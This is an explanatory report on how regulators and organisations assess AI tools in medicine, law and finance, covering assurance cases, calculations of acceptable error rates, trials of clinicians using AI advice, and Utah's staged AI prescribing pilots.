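Brokers and investment advisers have different supervisors but similar obligations when they use AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, reminded firms in 2024 that its rules apply whether a person or an AI does the work. Firms must supervise the tools they use and the messages they send to customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when making recommendations, and advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty. An adviser who used a model to recommend an unsuitable investment would still be bound by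 that duty, even if other advisers had rated the model highly.

The SEC has also acted against exaggerated claims. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false statements about their use of AI. A firm that advertises a tool as "ranked first by experts" should therefore be able to show what the experts compared and when.

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on its existing rules to regulate AI, including a duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It also helps firms with testing through two schemes, neither of which certifies a product. The Supercharged Sandbox gives firms computing power and data for early experiments. AI Live Testing lets firms work with the regulator while they test systems under real conditions, either close to release or already in use. Live testing can produce evidence that an arena can't, such as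 whether customers understood the advice and acted on it.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The category doesn't cover loans to companies, so a tool that reads corporate loan agreements falls outside it. EU data protection law also restricts decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

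### Three approaches and what they leave open

| | Medicine | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be satisfied | The FDA or a notified body for devices; otherwise the hospital | The client, the court and the lawyer's regulator | The institution's own reviewers, then its supervisor |
| What they assess | The finished product for a stated use | Whether the lawyer checked the work | The institution's tests and controls |
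| When | Mostly before sale | Mostly after something goes wrong | Before use and throughout it |
| Main evidence | Performance tests, clinical evidence and monitoring | Checks suited to the tool and task | Design review, real outcomes and monitoring |
| Use of expert votes | Supporting evidence at most | Choosing which tools to try | Comparing a tool with its rivals |

Of the three sectors, only medicine routinely has someone other than the buyer or seller review a product before people rely on it. But review depends on what the maker intends the product to do, so the FDA may review one assistant and not another that runs on the same model. Law avoids that problem because the duty to check applies to every tool, but the duty works only if lawyers have time to check and notice what is missing. Finance has the best way to find out whether a model works, which is to compare its output with real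 outcomes. But each bank can set its own performance thresholds, and outsiders may never see the results.

The FDA proposes independent judges, bank regulators want expertise and independence, and the American Bar Association leaves the amount of checking to the lawyer. None of the three specifies how many experts should judge a system or what experience they need, so a panel of three junior doctors and a panel of fifty specialists could both qualify. They also don't specify how closely experts should agree, or what to do when competent experts differ.

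These rules don't set a general limit on failures either, with good reason, since an error rate that is tolerable for advice on poison ivy would be disastrous for stroke treatment. Regulators could instead require every developer to state its own limit, the number of cases tested and the confidence level. The AI Act's duty to declare accuracy is a small step in this direction, since a developer could declare an average rubric score and leave out the share of answers with a severe error.

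Until regulators ask for more, a buyer can learn very little from the word "validated". Vendors may use it for a tool that made no severe errors in 50 answers or for one that made none in 3,000.

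## Building the case for use in high-stakes work

A hospital or firm that wants to rely on an AI tool can set out its reasons and remaining doubts in an assurance case. Expert votes can support part of that case, chiefly the choice of one tool over another. The rest depends on how often the tool makes severe errors and how many of them its users catch. Trials show that professionals sometimes accept wrong advice.

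### The parts of an assurance case

The organisation starts with a claim about a named version, task and group of users, and splits it into sub-claims that it can test separately. Each sub-claim needs evidence and a written assumption that connects the two. For example, a thousand answers that pharmacists graded last spring support a claim about next year only if next year's questions are similar. With the assumption written down, staff know what to watch for after release.

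The case should also include evidence against the claim, such as a failed test or a bad result at another hospital, and explain why the organisation still believes the claim. One named person then accepts the case and has the power to withdraw the tool. Utah asks for several of these elements from companies that want to test healthcare AI under relaxed state rules. The application form in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* requires any evidence that the product will work, benchmarks for moving to the next phase, and a plan for returning to the previous phase if results get worse.

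An expert-voted ranking supports some links in such an argument and not others:

| Link in the argument | What a ranking contributes |
|---|---|
| Staff are better served by this tool than by its rivals | Good evidence, if similar staff voted on similar questions and this version |
| Staff find the answers clear and usable | Some evidence, especially if voters gave reasons |
| Severe errors are rare | Almost none, because votes are relative and rare dangers seldom come up |
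| Reviewers catch errors when they are busy | None, because voters compare two answers and have no patient waiting |
| Patients or clients do better | None |

### Setting an acceptable failure rate

The acceptable rate depends on how well people do the work now, how serious the error is, and how often a reviewer catches it. If a tool makes a severe error in a share f of its answers and reviewers miss a share m of those errors, then f × m of the answers carry an uncorrected severe error. To keep that figure below a limit L, the organisation needs

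f < L / m

Suppose a hospital's doctors ask its pharmacists 20,000 medication questions a year. An audit finds a severe error in 1 answer in 1,000, or 20 a year, after the pharmacists' usual checks. The hospital decides to adopt an AI tool only if it halves that rate, to 1 in 2,000. A pharmacist will check every answer and will miss, say, 20% of the severe errors. To meet that target, the tool can make a severe error in at most 1 answer in 400 before the check. At that rate, it would make 50 severe errors a year, of which the pharmacists would catch 40 and miss 10.

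| Severe errors that reviewers miss | Highest acceptable rate for the tool | Errors getting through each year if the tool's rate is 1 in 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 200 | 5 |
| 20% | 1 in 400 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 25 |
| 100% (no review) | 1 in 2,000 | 50 |

If the pharmacists miss half the errors, 25 get through, and the hospital is worse off than before it bought the tool.

Each grade of error severity needs its own maximum rate. The hospital might tolerate a missing follow-up date in 1 answer in 50, but it could not accept a missed fatal drug interaction that often.

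The baseline is also uncertain. If the audit found 5 severe errors in 5,000 answers, the pharmacists' true rate could be from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430. If it is 1 in 3,100, a limit of 1 in 2,000 would allow care to become less safe, so the hospital should audit more answers or choose a stricter limit.

### How people perform with AI advice

People using a model may not do as well as the model does when tested alone. The largest gap comes from a trial by Bean and colleagues (2025), *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, which gave 1,298 members of the UK public written medical scenarios and asked them to identify likely conditions and decide where to seek help. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group who used whatever methods they normally would.

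Doctors did better in a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), which randomly assigned 92 physicians to manage written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, so in this trial the model's performance carried over to the doctors. It may not carry over on a ward where doctors don't have the extra two minutes.

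Korom and colleagues (2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI system that reviewed their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, which worked with OpenAI. The group with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the results that matter more, such as deaths, are harder to trace to the AI because they have many other causes. The MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes.

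For an assurance case, the most useful trials include wrong advice, because they test whether the reviewer catches it. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. One group saw the original suggestions, and the other saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Average diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those fell by about 23 percentage points, even though all the physicians had been trained to use AI. Because both groups had AI, the trial measures the harm from wrong advice, not the overall effect of using AI.

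*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a mixed result. The 46 physicians, whose work included assessing skin conditions, each made 16 paired decisions. Their invitations did not mention that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model was right on about 86% of the questions eligible for the study, so a doctor who accepted its answers would usually have been right. This may be how a habit of agreeing develops. Handler also notes research that raised concerns about reduced vigilance after prolonged AI use.

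Legal evidence supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025), 127 law students completed six tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with the legal research product Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, but o1-preview also introduced some invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much of it as work done without AI. A vote on overall quality could easily miss that difference.

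Most of these models are now several generations old, and newer ones probably give reviewers fewer errors to catch. Reviewers may also become less watchful as errors become rarer, so an organisation should test its own staff with the current tool. It could copy the design Wu and colleagues used in the NOHARM study, in which each physician handled two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked, in a balanced order. Each physician served as their own comparison, which helps when a hospital can spare only a few.

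### A full case for medication questions

The hospital in the earlier example might claim that during 2027, when doctors on adult wards ask version 4.2 of the assistant about doses and interactions and a pharmacist checks each answer, fewer than 1 answer in 2,000 will contain an uncorrected severe error. The hospital and the thresholds below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence and threshold | Assumption | What would defeat it |
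|---|---|---|---|
| The tool makes a severe error in fewer than 1 in 400 answers | Two pharmacists grade 1,475 answers to randomly sampled ward questions and find no severe error | Next year's questions will resemble the sample | One severe error in the test |
| Pharmacists miss fewer than 20% of severe errors | They miss at most 10 of 100 errors planted during ordinary shifts | Planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones | An eleventh miss |
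| Doctors wait for the check | Logs show them acting early on at most 2% of answers | The logs capture every use | More than 2% in any month |
| The tool recognises known fatal combinations | It flags all 300 in a set of constructed questions | The set covers the drugs this hospital uses | One missed combination |
| Checking doesn't delay urgent treatment | Pharmacists check 90% of urgent answers within ten minutes, day and night | Staffing stays the same | A lower share in any month |

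By the 3/n rule, 1,200 clean answers would be enough to show a rate below 1 in 400 with 95% confidence. The hospital needs 1,475 because its claim combines two estimates, and 97.5% confidence in each gives at least 95% confidence that both hold. At the same level, 10 misses out of 100 are consistent with a true miss rate of up to 17.6%. Adding the 2% of answers that doctors act on early gives

(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.176) / 400 ≈ 1 in 2,080

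which is just inside the limit. If doctors acted early on 5% of answers, the result would be about 1 in 1,840 and the claim would fail, although neither the tool nor the pharmacists had got any worse.

More than 80% of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, so about 80 of the 100 planted errors should be omissions too. The hospital also shouldn't plant them too often, because a pharmacist who finds an error in every fifth answer will read the others more suspiciously. Planting one in every 50 answers is a compromise, and it requires 5,000 answers, about three months of this hospital's questions. The software must withdraw every planted error before a doctor sees it. During those three months a second pharmacist should check every answer, since the hospital does not yet know how many errors the first one misses.

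The case should list the trial by Qazi and colleagues as counter-evidence, because wrong suggestions misled trained physicians in that trial. The hospital replies that it measured its own pharmacists' miss rate. Clinicians on the MOOVE platform also found more harmful answers to long cases than to short ones. The hospital should therefore report results for long questions separately and exclude those questions from the claim if the tool does worse on them.

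The chief pharmacist signs the case and can switch off the tool the same day without asking the vendor. Votes by the hospital's doctors may explain why the hospital tested this assistant rather than a rival, but no row of the table depends on those votes.

None of this shows that patients recover faster or suffer fewer injuries. To support such a claim, the hospital could introduce the tool ward by ward in random order and compare medication injuries on wards with and without it.

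### Shorter cases for a contract review and a credit memo

Suppose a law firm must find every clause that lets a supplier cancel if its customer is sold, and it claims that its tool misses fewer than 1% of these clauses. If only one contract in five has such a clause, a test on 300 contracts contains 60 clauses, and finding them all shows only that the miss rate is below about 5%. To support its claim, the firm needs to test the tool on either 1,500 contracts or 300 that lawyers have already found to contain the clause.

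Review gives less protection here than in the hospital. A lawyer who checks only the clauses the tool has found will notice a false alarm but can't notice a missing clause. For omissions, m is 100%, so the tool has to meet the firm's limit without help from review. The evidence applies only if the next deal's contracts resemble the test set, so a batch of poor scans or foreign-law contracts would need a new test. The supervising partner should have lawyers read a random sample of contracts in full on every deal. If they find even one missed clause, the firm should stop relying on the tool for the remaining contracts. Lawyers' votes can help the firm choose a tool whose summaries are easy to work from.

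A bank might claim that fewer than 1% of its final credit memos misstate a key figure or omit a covenant breach. If analysts miss 40% of such errors in AI drafts, up to 2.5% of the drafts may contain one, and a sample of about 120 drafts with no such errors would support that limit. The bank assumes that analysts compare the drafts with the borrower's accounts rather than just read them for sense, which it could test by planting errors.

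Credit officers' votes show which drafts they find clear, but a persuasive memo may discourage questions about a weak borrower. The claim covers the memo's accuracy, not the quality of the lending decision. The credit officer who signs the memo should be accountable for it.

### Staged release in Utah

A developer can collect some of this evidence by releasing a tool in stages and reducing human review as results come in. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, whose AI issues initial prescriptions for acne, in a pilot with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without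 prior approval and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

The 500 probably includes the first 100. If none of the first 100 patients receives a severely wrong prescription, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 clean cases, the upper limit is 0.6%, or about 1 in 170. If the physicians notice only 80% of severe errors, those limits rise to 3.7% and 0.75%. A clean record is also quite likely for a tool that isn't very safe:

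| True rate of severe errors | Chance of 100 clean patients | Chance of 500 clean patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 in 200 | 61% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% |

The first stage can therefore expose a bad tool, but it can't show that a tool is safe enough to run without prior approval. The limits on what the AI may prescribe probably protect patients more than the first 100 reviews do. It can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it before it does much harm. The same schedule would be reckless for blood thinners, where one wrong dose can cause a fatal bleed.

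The weekly sample is weak at finding rare errors. Suppose the AI issues 100 prescriptions a week, 1 in 500 is severely wrong, and a physician checks 10 a week. The physician would have a 35% chance of going a year without seeing a severe error.

As evidence, Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations. That figure doesn't measure how often the recommendations are wrong, since clinicians may disagree over a matter of taste or agree with a mistaken recommendation. The American College of Physicians (ACP) made a similar objection to an earlier Utah pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. It wrote that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use, partly because a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

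The Doctronic pilot has longer stages. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they go out, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The list of benchmarks includes how often the AI agrees with physicians but sets no pass mark. TechTarget reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of early cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. If the same split applies to the first 250 patients, only about 180 of them test the AI's decision to renew. Finding no severe errors would then show a severe-error rate below 1.7%, rather than the 1.2% that 250 tests would support.

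In an update on the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* about three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had graded its disagreements with physicians by risk, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These grades are more informative than an agreement rate, although the company assigned them itself. The state also disclosed that outside testers had found vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse, and it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

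In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That reason holds for the first phase but not for the later ones, which worry the ACP most. The state requires "consistent safety" before the next phase and can cancel the pilot if Doctronic misses its safety benchmarks. A published number would let the board check that decision.

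The later phases also make it harder to say who is accountable. A pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that a Doctronic physician will remain the listed prescriber even when the AI decides alone, and that the company has accepted liability. The health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. Nolla's contract (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*) bars the company from disclaiming liability for medical harm in its terms of service. This helps injured patients seek compensation, but a physician who sees a prescription only afterwards, or never, still has no way to stop it.

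### When to test again

The evidence in an assurance case applies to one system used in one way. Certain changes should automatically reopen it:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | The severe-error tests, followed by a period of full review |
| Changed retrieval sources (the databases the tool searches) | Questions whose answers depend on those sources, including their citations |
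| New law or treatment guideline | The affected questions, after experts update the reference answers |
| New user group | The tests of how people use the tool; patients need their own trial |
| Serious incident | A search for similar past answers and a test of that kind of error, with the affected use suspended |

Buyers need a contract that requires the vendor to announce changes. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla, all parties must sign any change to the approved plan. If a change in the law affects the agreement, the state can require an amendment, and the pilot ends if the parties can't agree on one.

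Some deterioration has no obvious cause, so the organisation also needs an alarm. If the hospital's tool makes severe errors at the limit of 1 in 400, its pharmacists should catch about 3.3 a month. An alarm set at eight catches a month would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the tool's error rate doubled, the alarm would take about three months on average to go off, and the pharmacists would miss roughly five severe errors in that time. A lower threshold would set the alarm off sooner but cause more false alarms.

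If pharmacists catch fewer errors, the tool may have improved, or the pharmacists may have stopped reading closely. The hospital can tell which only if it keeps planting errors after the tool's release.

### Independence and adverse results

The people who grade the answers shouldn't work for the tool's vendor or have chosen the tool themselves. Doctronic's early results came from its own physicians, and according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's contract lets the company give de-identified patient data to outside auditors the state has vetted. A hospital could put a similar clause in its own contract, along with the right to publish the auditors' findings.

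Publication matters because a company can repeat a small test until it gets a clean result. A tool that makes a severe error in 1 case in 200 has a 61% chance of making none in a test of 100 cases. If its maker runs five such tests, there is a 99% chance that at least one is clean. A buyer who sees only that test will think the tool is safer than it is. The evaluator should therefore register each test before it starts, with the number of cases and the pass mark, and publish the result even if the tool fails or the vendor withdraws.

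Utah requires Doctronic to report harm, complaints and legal action to the state within 30 days of the pilot's end. Hospitals and firms rarely have a similar duty when they stop using a tool. They should still publish why they stopped and which version they used, because other organisations may be relying on it.
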